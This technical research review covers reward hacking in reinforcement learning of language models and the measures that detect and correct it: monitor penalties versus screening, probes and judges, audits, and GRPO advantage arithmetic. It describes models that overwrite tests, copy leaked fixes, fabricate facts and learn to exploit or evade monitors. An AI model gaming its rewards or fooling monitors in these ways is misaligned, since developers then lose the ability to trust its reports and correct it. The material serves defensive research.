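A developer can either penalize the responses a monitor flags or screen them out. A penalty lowers a flagged response's reward. In these experiments it subtracted 3 points, so a caught hack earned 0.5, the same as a wrong answer that compiles. Screening removes the flagged response before advantages are calculated, so its reward has no effect on training.

The preliminary experiments tried both methods with five monitors and ran each combination three times. The first monitor used perfect labels from the real tests, the second used the same labels with 10% flipped at random, and the third used them with 30% flipped. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The fifth was a judge, a second language model that reads the response.

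With perfect labels, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it to 0.9%. Both methods produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole. With 90% accurate labels, penalties allowed hacking in 15% of responses on average. Penalties based on the probe allowed no hacking, although the probe was only 80% accurate. With screening, the model hacked in one of the three runs that used the probe and two of the three that used the judge. The judge was more effective when used for penalties than for screening. It was only about 50% accurate during training, but it still flagged 85% to 95% of hacks.

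Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate of 40% to 60%, so an average of 15% came from one run with a high rate and two with almost none. Four of the fifteen screening runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one of the fifteen penalty runs. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Luck early in training seems to determine whether a run learns to hack. In the penalty run that failed, the monitor missed a few hacks around step 50, when hacks were still rare. That briefly raised the average reward for hacking above the average for all responses, so training reinforced hacking. By step 100, about 20% of responses were hacks. The monitor was still catching 90% of them, but a hack now earned 0.8 points on average, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary failure.

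### Why hacking returned under screening

The full 2026 study used ten runs per setup and doubled their length to 400 steps. Hacking emerged in four of the ten runs that used perfect labels for screening, even though the screen removed every hack.

The cause was behavior that resembled hacking but did not meet the definition. Some responses overwrote the test function but also solved the problem, so they passed the screen and earned full reward, which reinforced the overwriting. The screen had removed the hacks that would have shown this behavior failing.

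A group of 16 responses might contain eight hacks, six ordinary failures and two correct solutions, one of which also overwrites the test function. With penalties, the hacks and failures earn 0.5 each and the correct solutions earn 3.5 each. The average is 0.875, so each correct solution has an advantage of +2.625 and every other response has −0.375. The advantages of the nine responses that overwrite the function add up to −0.375, so the update discourages overwriting. Screening deletes the eight hacks and raises the average to 1.25. The one remaining response that overwrites the function then has an advantage of +2.25, with no negative advantages from the hacks to offset it.

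Screening also shrinks the batch. In one preliminary run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all responses. Few of the remaining responses were correct, so the hacks the probe missed looked like the best of them and soon dominated the updates.

### How accurate a penalty monitor must be

The deterrence condition from the first section gives a rough answer. Let r be the share of hacks that the monitor flags, e the share of honest responses that it flags by mistake, and s the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. With a 3-point penalty, a hack earns 3.5 − 3r on average and an honest attempt that compiles earns 0.5 + 3s − 3e. Honest work pays better when

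r − e > 1 − s.

Around the time hacking broke out, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded, so r − e had to exceed 0.65. A monitor with 90% accuracy meets this condition. A hack then earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, matching Wong and colleagues' figures. But the condition is harder to meet on harder problems. If the model never solves a problem, even a perfect monitor with this penalty only lowers the reward for hacking to that of a failed attempt.

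The table applies the condition to four monitors from the full study. The rates for the judge and the probe come from tests on sample responses before training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged (r) | Honest responses flagged (e) | r − e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| Labels 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |

The judge and the probe are both below 0.65, and most runs that used them for penalties ended in hacking. However, the 70%-accurate labels did at least as well as the judge, despite a much lower r − e. Policies sometimes learned to exploit flaws in a monitor, which they can't do when errors are random.

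A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work. Before training, two judges, Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1, each flagged about 67% of hacks and made similar numbers of false alarms. GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training, and the models trained with it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

The condition also explains why light penalties did not stop hacking at all in the experiments. Halving the penalty doubles the required r − e to 1.3, but r − e cannot exceed 1.

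Easier problems help by raising s. On the standard problems, every run without a monitor ended in hacking. On problems that the model could initially solve 49% of the time, 60% of the runs without a monitor ended in hacking, and it began about 70 steps later.

Using a monitor that misses most hacks at random is like auditing at a low rate. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) compared penalties with gradient routing, a method that steers what the model learns from flagged episodes into a part of the network that developers can remove. In six environments, it varied the share of detectable hacks that the monitor flagged from 100% down to 10%. Gradient routing led to less hacking than penalties at every level, and it often reduced hacking substantially even at 10%. But it often made the model worse at the intended task.

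### What false alarms cost

When hacks are rare, almost all flags are mistakes. At the start of training, a monitor with 90% accuracy flags about 26 honest responses in every batch of 256, but catches a hack only about once every five batches.

GRPO gives each response a single score, so a penalty does not show which part of the response was at fault. If the monitor wrongly flags a correct solution, the penalty cancels the 3 points the solution earned, so it scores no better than a failure. After many such mistakes, the model can also learn to avoid harmless features of its own code.

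The noise weakens learning even when the mistakes are random. If the model solves 20% of problems, the difference between right and wrong answers gives rewards a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Random false alarms on 10% of responses raise this to 1.5, and on 30% to about 1.8. Because these runs divided advantages by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a correct answer shrinks by about a fifth at the 10% rate and a third at the 30% rate.

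In the preliminary experiments, less accurate monitors produced models that were worse at programming. Screening did less damage than penalties, because wrongly screening out a response only loses data. At equal monitor accuracy, screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems than penalized models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.3.

Large penalties made the damage much worse. In one setup, the penalty rose with the probe's score, up to 6 points, so nearly every response lost some points. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems. A typical response was a function that returned its input, which earned 0.45 points because it compiled and the probe gave it a low score. An honest attempt with a high probe score could end up far below zero. The first section raised this danger of huge penalties.

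### Two other tasks and revised advice

The full study added two tasks with less obvious forms of cheating. In one, the model answers patients' medical questions and earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer. It also earns half a point for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests, and training makes it more likely to do so. In the other, the model writes short biographies, and the reward gives double weight to the number of facts. Without a monitor, training raised the score for detail from 0.30 to 0.96 by teaching the model to invent facts. The share of claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%.

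Wong and colleagues then made the monitors more sensitive, added easier problems, replaced the judge with a more capable one, and used the probe for screening instead of penalties. On the medical task, these changes together cut hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with training without a monitor, down to the level of training without the loophole. The medical probe wrongly flagged 48% of honest responses in advance tests, yet screening with it lowered performance by only 1.2 points. On the biography task, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe by only 9.

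The probe in the preliminary experiments was trained on examples of the hack it was meant to catch. It looked like an excellent monitor, and the results favored penalties, but developers who already know about a hack can usually close the loophole. In the full study, the standard probe was trained on general examples of deception instead, and penalties based on it mostly failed.

Wong and colleagues now recommend using probes to screen responses rather than to penalize them, because penalties gave the model more opportunity to learn to evade the probes. They pair screening with a sensitive monitor so that it also removes many of the failed or unnecessary attempts to overwrite the tests. But screening brought no benefit with judges, and on the biography task it made the probe slightly less effective.

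### Reports from large training runs

Developers of larger models now check for hacks during training too. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on 25,000 trajectories per step. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task. On programming tasks, a common hack was to copy the published fix for a bug, which the agent could find by, for example, installing a newer version of the software.

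For most of the programming tasks, another AI model examines the attempts in each group that contains both passes and failures. It can inspect the code and run its own tests. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, it sets that attempt's reward to zero before advantages are calculated. Grading of all kinds cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for this model.

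Setting the reward to zero treats a caught hack as an ordinary failure. To deter hacking under the condition above, assuming no false alarms, the grader must then catch more than a fraction 1 − s of hacks, or more than half on tasks the model solves half the time. This mild correction can work when a grader examines nearly every relevant attempt, but at a 1% audit rate it would deter hacking only on tasks the model almost always solves.

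Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training, but that could still be as many as 500 per step. The figure also excludes hacks the grader missed, and there could be many of these if the grader misses the same kinds of hacks as the tests. The low rate is partly due to Xiaomi's work before training. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions from the tasks and had another AI agent search for exploits, and it repeated the process until the agent found none.

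*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) reports an even lower rate for Occamy-1.0, a model that performs office tasks. Automatic detectors screen each trajectory for signs of cheating, then a reviewer examines it in context. Any suspicious case gets a second, independent review, and the team checks the most serious ones against the raw record of the agent's actions. The team confirms a hack only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

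The latest audit confirmed four hacks in 4,352 trajectories, or about 0.09%. All four came from repeated attempts at the same task, so they are closer to one faulty task than to four independent cases. The team attributes the hacking it saw to flaws in its tasks and grading rather than to strategic deception by the model. Because only one task was involved, this result is weak evidence about what the model would do if it found other loopholes.

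The team also found that hacks can enter training through the choice of tasks. Developers often select tasks on which a model sometimes succeeds. One task required a broken tool, so no honest attempt could succeed, but an agent could still earn reward by reading the underlying database directly. The occasional success made the task look suitable for training, where it would have rewarded the exploit again. The team now checks for hacking when it selects tasks as well as during training.

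## Partial audits when the automatic check cannot see its own errors

The monitors in Wong and colleagues' experiments used information from outside the training run, such as labels from the real tests or a judge's understanding of the task. A developer without such information has only the weak verifier's scores, which are the same for a hack and a correct response. Moya and colleagues worked out when training on those scores makes hacking worse, proved that no one can detect the problem from the scores alone, and designed a correction that uses audits.

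### How reward can rise while correctness falls

In their analysis, the weak verifier gives a reward of 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to each one it rejects. It accepts every correct response, along with some incorrect ones, called hacks. If the model gives a correct response with probability G and a hack with probability H, the verifier accepts with probability V = G + H, and the hacked share of accepted responses is q = H/V.

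The average reward equals V, so shifting probability from correct responses to hacks leaves it unchanged. Correctness, G, equals V(1 − q). It gains when acceptance rises and loses when the hacked share rises. If V′ and q′ are the rates at which V and q change during training, reward rises while correctness falls whenever

V × q′ > (1 − q) × V′.

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift toward hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Suppose acceptance rises from 70% to 80%. If the share of accepted responses that are hacks rises from 30% to 35%, correctness still improves from 49% to 52%. If that share rises to 50% instead, correctness drops to 40%, although the reward is equally high in both cases.

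### Two forces behind the hacked share

Moya and colleagues attribute changes in the hacked share to two effects. Hack bias arises because hacks influence the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training reinforces a common hack more than a rare one. Correctness-to-hack leakage arises when a change that favors correct responses over rejected ones favors hacks even more. For example, if correct programs tend to be shorter than rejected ones and hacks are shorter still, an update toward shorter programs favors hacks the most. If hacks were longer than correct programs, leakage would be negative and the same update would disfavor hacks.

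Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. With exact gradients and very small steps, the hacked share grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The term before the plus sign is leakage, and the term after it is hack bias. Hack bias is never negative and increases with q, so a hack can reinforce itself once it is common. If leakage is positive, the hacked share grows no matter how rare hacks are.

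In one simulation, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so the hacked share should have grown from the outset only if it started above 25%. When it started at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. When it started at 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% correctness fell throughout. Changing only the rejected responses' features, so that leakage started at −3, kept correctness rising even when the hacked share started at 30%.

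The theory assumes that the verifier always accepts the same hacks. If its errors were random, a wrong response that passed once would probably fail on another attempt, and correct responses would receive more reward on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that random errors mainly slow learning down, as long as the verifier accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones.

Fixed errors in the check do not always spread during training, either. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on programming exercises that had about three tests each. Many wrong programs passed, but over 400 steps their share stayed flat for two of the models and declined for the third. For the main model, a comparison run with about a hundred different tests per exercise ended only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new problems, with an upper limit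 of 0.75 points. The wrong programs looked like honest mistakes, and the models already made them before training. Such mistakes may have so much in common with correct programs that s_H and s_G are nearly equal, which would make both leakage and hack bias small.

### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues later gave a language model a task that shows why a developer cannot simply look for hacks in the training data. Each prompt contains six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 121122 becomes 122112122121. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt also includes a hint, such as 111222111221, that ends correctly but is otherwise wrong, so copying it is a hack.

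An analyst could have the complete record of a training run, including every prompt, response, reward and gradient, and still not know what the prompts ask for. The rewards would be equally consistent with a task of applying the rule and a task of copying the hint.

The proof compares two training runs with the same initial model, verifier and random choices. In one run, some of the responses the verifier accepts are correct and the rest are hacks. In the other, the labels of all accepted responses are swapped. Both runs start with the same prompt and produce the same response, which gets the same reward because the verifier's check does not depend on the labels. The model therefore gets the same update in both runs and produces the same next response. By induction, the two records are identical at every step of training.

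An alarm that uses only the record cannot reliably detect hacks. It goes off equally often whether all accepted responses are correct or some are hacks, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to identify them. Any guess about a particular accepted response is right under one definition of correctness and wrong under the swapped one. The error probabilities under the two definitions therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

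No method can guarantee what Moya and colleagues call selective control, which means making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. Swapping the labels turns hacks into correct responses and vice versa, so an update that reduces hacks under one labeling reduces correct responses under the other.

The last result applies to a common defense, penalizing a model for moving far from its starting point. The penalty limits how much hacking can grow, but it also pulls back a model that has learned to be right more often. The researchers also simulated several strengths of another penalty, which discourages steep changes in reward. Some updates achieved selective control under one definition of correctness, but none achieved it under both.

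An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), also considers different true rewards that produce identical observations. It describes a household robot that gets the maximum reward reading whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. From its readings alone, the robot cannot rule out that showering is truly good and its other readings are false. The paper proves that the robot can learn the true rewards if it can also get information about the shower from somewhere its sensors work, for example by asking a person in the kitchen. Audits likewise give training a source of information outside the faulty automatic check.

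All three impossibility results concern guarantees that hold for every definition of correctness the verifier allows. A judge that understands the prompt can rule out many of these definitions, so the results do not conflict with the success of some monitors.

### Adding audits to the update

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of each training step. Their method, projected audit correction, has four stages:

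1. The developer samples responses, scores them with the weak verifier and estimates ∇V, the direction in which acceptance rises fastest.
2. Auditors check some of the accepted responses. From the hacks they find, the developer estimates ∇H, the direction in which hacking rises fastest. Inverse-propensity weighting makes up for the hacks that nobody audited.
3. The developer removes the part of ∇H that lies along ∇V, which leaves D = ∇H − [(∇H · ∇V)/|∇V|²] ∇V.
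4. The model moves in the direction ∇V − λD, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Because D is perpendicular to ∇V, subtracting it does not change how fast acceptance rises at that moment. Acceptance is the sum of correct responses and hacks, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses. The probability of hacks falls when

λ|D|² > ∇H · ∇V.

The right side is the rate at which ordinary training increases hacks, so the correction must outweigh that pressure.

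A model with two parameters shows what the projection adds. Let ∇G = (3, −1) and ∇H = (2, 1), so ∇V = (5, 0) and D = (0, 1). The table gives the resulting rates of change in arbitrary units.

| Direction of the update | Hacks | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| ∇V, no correction | +10 | +15 |
| ∇V − 2.5∇H, mild correction without projection | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| ∇V − 12∇H, strong correction without projection | −50 | −45 |
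| ∇V − 12D, strong correction with projection | −2 | +27 |

Without the projection, selective control requires a λ between 2 and 3, because a stronger correction also suppresses correct responses. Any λ above 10 works once the projection is added. In a simulation with a small neural network, the unprojected correction at first lowered correct responses along with hacks. The projected correction lowered hacks and raised correct responses throughout.

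The projection has a weakness on hard tasks. Since ∇G and ∇H sum to ∇V, D is also the part of ∇G perpendicular to ∇V, with its sign reversed. When the model almost never answers correctly, ∇G is close to zero, so D is too. The method shifts probability from hacks to correct responses, so it needs some correct responses.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem behind the method guarantees selective control at a given moment if the condition above holds and the audits cover every hack the model has any chance of producing. A stronger version limits the hacked share over a whole stretch of training. It requires |D|²/V to be at least κq throughout, for some positive constant κ, so that the correction never becomes too weak for the amount of hacking. If B is the most that ordinary training pushes up the logarithm of H/G per unit of time, the hacked share at time t is at most

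q(0) × e^(−λκt) + [B/(4λκ)] × (1 − e^(−λκt)).

The initial hacked share decays exponentially, but steady pressure toward hacks can leave a remainder of up to B/(4λκ). Doubling the strength of the correction halves this upper bound.

Full audit coverage is unrealistic for a language model, but partial coverage can still work if the audited hacks are similar enough to the others that correcting for them also reduces hacking overall. In simulations with a fixed set of audited responses, hacks remained common when few of the audited responses were hacks.

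Random audits avoid permanent gaps and make the estimate of ∇H right on average. But the estimate from a single batch can be so noisy that the correction increases hacking, and the theorem does not cover this case.

### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues tested partial audits on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They first trained it on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers that the verifier rejects. After this training, it gave correct answers 30.5% and hacks 39.1% of the time. They then ran reinforcement learning for 20 rounds of 16 responses each. The table shows each method's average results on new prompts over five runs.

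| Training method | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, so the run looked almost completely successful by the only measure available during training. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses kept almost all of the benefit of auditing every one, with an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. Auditing half did slightly worse than auditing a quarter, probably by chance.

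The projection did not improve the final results, but it made learning faster. With full auditing, the projected correction reached 85% correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 66% for the unprojected one.

The experiment is an easy case for sparse audits because hacks were common from the start, with about six in the first round of 16 responses. Auditing 25% of responses gives an 82% chance of catching at least one of six hacks, while auditing 1% gives a 6% chance. At 1%, an entire run of this size would include about three audits. Hacks were initially far rarer in the programming task from the previous section.

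The researchers also rescaled every correction to be at least as large as the ordinary training step, so one caught hack could change the model about as much as several. When all accepted responses have the same audit rate, this rescaling also cancels the division by that rate. The result shows that a few audits can point training in the right direction, but the experiment did not test the very large weights that inverse-propensity weighting produces at low audit rates.

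The audit labels were perfect because a program could compute the right answer. Human reviewers of long agent tasks will make mistakes, and if they always approve a certain kind of hack, the swapping argument applies to their audits as it did to the verifier. The task was also narrow, with a single obvious hack and test prompts that reused the rules from training.

### Occasional true checks in larger models

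Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tried a simpler remedy on 1.7- and 7-billion-parameter models they trained to add and subtract decimals. In some runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy leveled off too early. When it was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

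The researchers then replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect verifier on every tenth step mostly restored accuracy in the runs that had leveled off. In the runs that had collapsed, it only slightly delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step. A caught error received the same reward as an ordinary failure, so with a perfect check every tenth step, a wrong answer containing the keyword still received an average reward of 0.9. A heavier penalty for caught errors might have worked with less frequent checks.

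Even in the successful runs, the models usually kept triggering the verifier's error, but they learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted nearly everything, so almost all of the training signal came from the true checks.

Random audits with inverse-propensity weighting have also suppressed hacking in a model with three billion parameters. But Li and colleagues found that the model ended up 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than with targeted audits on the same budget.

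## Random and targeted audits on a fixed budget in language-model training

Suppose a developer can audit only a third of the responses that pass the automatic check. Li and colleagues tested several ways of choosing that third during GRPO training. When they chose at random, between 36% and 56% of responses were still hacks at the end of training. When they first audited the problems with the fewest passing responses, hacking almost disappeared. The difference comes from how GRPO uses rewards to update the model.

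### How GRPO scores a group of responses

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for training a model on mathematics problems. The original form of GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the LeetCode environment, a pass earns a = 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earns b = 0.5. If one of four responses to a problem is a hack that passes and the other three fail, the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The hack has an advantage of (3.5 − 1.25)/1.5 = +1.5 and each failure has −0.5.

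The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a hack's advantage depends on the responses around it. If three of the four are hacks, each has an advantage of only +0.5. If all four are hacks, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In general, when k of the K responses in a group pass, each pass has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)).

The table gives the values for groups of 16, the size used in the LeetCode experiments.

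| Passes in the group | Advantage of each pass | Total over all passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 5.12 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 6.71 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 7.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 | 6.71 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

A hack therefore gains most when almost nothing else in its group passes. Dividing by the standard deviation increases the contrast. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that the model has the least to learn from these problems, since the useful information is in those it solves about half the time. Some developers now skip the division. Even then, a lone pass in a group of 16 scores 2.8 points above the group's average, while each of eight passes scores only 1.5 above.

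### What reward a caught hack should get

An obvious choice is to score a caught hack as a failure, so that c = b. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) does this when training coding agents. But in a group of one caught hack and three failures, every advantage is then zero, as in the first section's example. The audit prevents this group from reinforcing the hack, but it doesn't reverse the reinforcement from earlier groups.

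Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack the reward 2b − a, which is as far below the reward for a failure, b, as the reward for a pass, a, is above it. This "reflected penalty" equals −2.5 in LeetCode and reverses the advantages in that group, to −1.5 for the hack and +0.5 for each failure. They proved that if auditors check every pass, this exact reversal occurs in any group whose passes are all hacks and whose other responses all earn b.

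When training divides by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty hardly matters in such a group. A caught hack's reward of −0.25 also becomes −1.5, because the standard deviation shrinks with the penalty. In one LeetCode run with targeted audits, a penalty of −0.25 also stopped hacking. The reward for a caught hack has to be below b, but it doesn't have to be far below.

Scoring a caught hack as a failure (c = b) works better when the group also contains a correct response. With one hack, one correct response and two failures, the correct response ends up at +1.5 and the caught hack at −0.5. Its weakness is mostly confined to groups with no correct response, which tend to come from hard problems, where hacks are also most common. At the start of the LeetCode experiments, the model hacked in 7.7% of its responses to the hardest third of a set of new problems and in none of those to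 the easiest third.

### Which responses to audit

Auditing a group in which all k passes are hacks takes k audits. With the reflected penalty, each audit turns one hack's positive advantage into an equally large negative one. If the developer uses eight audits on one group with eight hacks, the hacks' advantages change by 15.5 in total. Using them on eight groups with one hack each produces a total change of 60.

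Li and colleagues' rule follows from this. It sorts the groups in a batch by their number of passes and audits every pass in each group, starting with the group that has the fewest. When the next group would exceed the budget, the rule audits that group with a probability that keeps the average number of audits on target. Sorting requires no extra verification because the weak verifier has already counted the passes.

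They proved that this rule leaves the least total advantage on hacks among rules that choose whole groups to audit by pass count and use a fixed penalty. The proof requires that an audit be worth at least as much in a group with few passes as in one with many. Lone passes have larger advantages, which helps meet this condition, but hacks must also not be much rarer among them. In practice hacks were more common there. During the first five LeetCode steps, 55% to 63% of audits in low-pass groups found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% in randomly chosen groups. This makes sense, because a pass is more suspicious on a problem where most attempts fail.

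### The two environments

Li and colleagues used two environments. One was the LeetCode environment with the replaceable test function, which Wong and colleagues had built to study monitors. The other was the number game with a target that the model can rewrite, which Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Countdown-Code*. Given 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 23, an honest answer uses each number once, as in 2 + 3 × 7. A model that cheats might answer 2 + 3 + 7 and change the target to 12. The supplied test accepts this, while an audit compares the answer with the original problem.

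Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this game, and only two learned to hack. One was Qwen2.5-3B, the model Li and colleagues chose. It hacked in about 60% of its responses, always by changing the target. This makes it convenient for testing audits, but it learns this hack more readily than most models do.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
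| Weights trained | A small added set | All |
| Responses per step | 16 problems × 16 | 32 problems × 8 |
| Reward for a pass (a) | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for an ordinary failure (b) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reflected penalty (2b − a) | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Hacks at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Share of passes audited | 33% | 28% |

Every run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that had already learned to hack in training without audits. The main comparisons used three random seeds (three runs that differ only by chance), while many of the others used one. Li and colleagues recorded the measures and decision rule for each comparison before starting its runs.

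### Random audits failed and targeted audits worked

The table shows the share of LeetCode responses that were hacks in the last ten steps. The ranges cover three seeds, but the run without audits had only one seed.

| Passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% |
| A third, single responses at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third, whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36–52% |
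| A third, low-pass groups first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% |

With low-pass audits, hacking fell to almost nothing within about ten steps. These runs used about half as many audits as the runs with random audits, because the budget is a share of passes and there are fewer passes once the hacks are gone. Each low-pass run used about 1,350 audits, covering 13% of all responses. At fifteen minutes per audit, that takes 338 hours, compared with 2,560 to read every response.

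Models trained with random group audits also hacked in 49% to 62% of their responses to problems they had not trained on, compared with at most 0.3% for models trained with low-pass audits. The two groups were about equally accurate on those problems, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed the hacking.

Hack counts can also understate how often models overwrite the test function. On the easiest third of another set of new problems, the models trained with random group audits overwrote it in 98.6% of responses, but only 1.9% of responses counted as hacks because the solutions were usually correct as well. On the hardest third, they overwrote it in 94% of responses, and 31.8% counted as hacks.

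Targeted audits did not work when caught hacks counted as ordinary failures. In single runs with eight groups audited per step, the final hacking rate was 46% when the audits covered the groups with the fewest passes and 42% when they covered random groups. With the reflected penalty, auditing the eight lowest groups reduced the rate to 0.04%. When caught hacks counted only as failures, hacking had time to spread. The share of all hacks found in groups where at least 12 of the 16 responses passed rose from about half to more than 80%, and by then the low-pass groups contained no more hacks than random ones.

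In Countdown-Code, a single run with random group audits ended with 50% hacks, compared with 0.1% with low-pass audits. It used 69% more audits, and accuracy on new problems also fell by 5.3 percentage points.

### How small the budget can be

Low-pass audits still worked in LeetCode with a budget of 20% of passes, and two runs ended with 0.1% and 0.3% hacks. With a budget of 10%, two runs ended with 40% and 45% hacks, because the audits in the low-pass groups were too few to outweigh the reinforcement of all the other hacks.

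The smaller budget saved almost no audits. One 10% run used 801, while the 20% runs used roughly 800 to 870. When audits fail to suppress hacking, hacks keep passing, so auditing a fixed share of passes still takes many audits.

The budget a developer needs also seems to depend on when audits begin. The runs above started from step 80 of the unaudited training. In a separate pilot that started from step 120, low-pass audits of 20% of passes left hacking at 31%. That is only one run, but it suggests that a developer who waits until hacking is well established will need more audits to remove it.

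Larger corrections can make up for a small audit budget of 10%. Li and colleagues multiplied each audited group's change in advantages by 3.1, and hacking fell to 0.04%. The run used only 456 audits, which covered 4.5% of all responses and took 114 hours of reading.

### The deterrence condition applied to these runs

Li and colleagues analyze advantages, but their rewards also fit Becker's arithmetic. If auditors catch a third of hacks in LeetCode, a hack earns on average

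0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) = 1.52.

An ordinary failure earns 0.5, so hacking still earns more. To deter it, the reward for a caught hack would have to be below about −5.6. The same calculation for Countdown-Code gives 0.64 for a hack and 0.2 for a failure. The reflected penalty cannot deter hacking at these audit rates, because it makes the loss from being caught exactly twice the gain from hacking. Deterrence therefore requires auditing more than half of all hacks, whatever the rewards are.

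Competence lowers this threshold when hacking replaces an honest attempt, as in Countdown-Code. In LeetCode, however, a model can overwrite the test function and still write the best solution it can. If the solution is right, the response earns 3.5 either way. If it is wrong, overwriting the tests raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1.52. The model learned to overwrite the tests even when its solution was right. After random group audits, at least 97% of the correct responses in the last ten steps did so.

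The condition therefore predicts that random audits will fail, as they did in both environments. It also wrongly predicts that low-pass audits, which check the same share of passes, will fail.

A small batch shows why. Suppose three groups of 16 responses contain 2, 4 and 12 hacks and no correct responses, and the developer can afford six audits for the 18 hacks. Low-pass audits cover the first two groups completely. Six hacks then receive −2.5 and twelve keep 3.5, for an average of 1.5. If the developer instead audits each group with a probability of one-third, the expected average is also 1.5. The totals of the hacks' advantages are very different:

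| Audits | Average reward of a hack | Total advantage of the hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | +18.5 |
| Each group with probability one-third | 1.5 | +6.2 |
| Low-pass groups first | 1.5 | −5.1 |

Random audits weaken the reinforcement of hacking, while low-pass audits reverse it. The third group still contains twelve uncaught hacks, but their rewards are compared mostly with one another, so each hack is reinforced only a little. Becker's condition leaves out this effect because a burglar's haul is worth the same to him however many other burglars succeed. Low-pass audits resemble concentrating patrols on one stretch of road, but patrols deter drivers only if they know where the patrols are, whereas low-pass audits work even if the model doesn't know which groups auditors check.

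### Why a larger penalty may not help

Hacking can persist even when audits meet the deterrence condition. In two LeetCode runs, Li and colleagues audited 40% of groups at random and gave caught hacks a reward of −11.5. A hack then earned −2.5 on average, far less than a failure, but hacking persisted in both runs.

The reason is that these runs divided advantages by the standard deviation, so in a group whose passes are all hacks, −11.5 produces exactly the same advantages as −2.5. Auditing 40% of such groups reverses the push toward hacking in those groups but leaves it intact in the other 60%, so hacks still gain on balance. Advantages in a group of 16 cannot fall below −3.75, much as a fine cannot take more than the offender has.

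The same penalty worked better when Li and colleagues applied it to single responses chosen at random, still at a 40% rate. One run ended with less than 2% hacks and the other with 13.7%, both more than 30 percentage points below the runs that audited whole groups. As the first section explained, one very low reward also shrinks the advantages of any uncaught hacks in the same group, whereas random audits of whole groups don't affect the advantages in the groups they skip.

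A heavy penalty can also appear to work and then fail. With low-pass audits of 10% of passes, the −11.5 penalty cut hacking to 2% by about step 20, but hacking was back to 10% by the last few steps. When Li and colleagues continued the run, it reached 45% within ten more steps.

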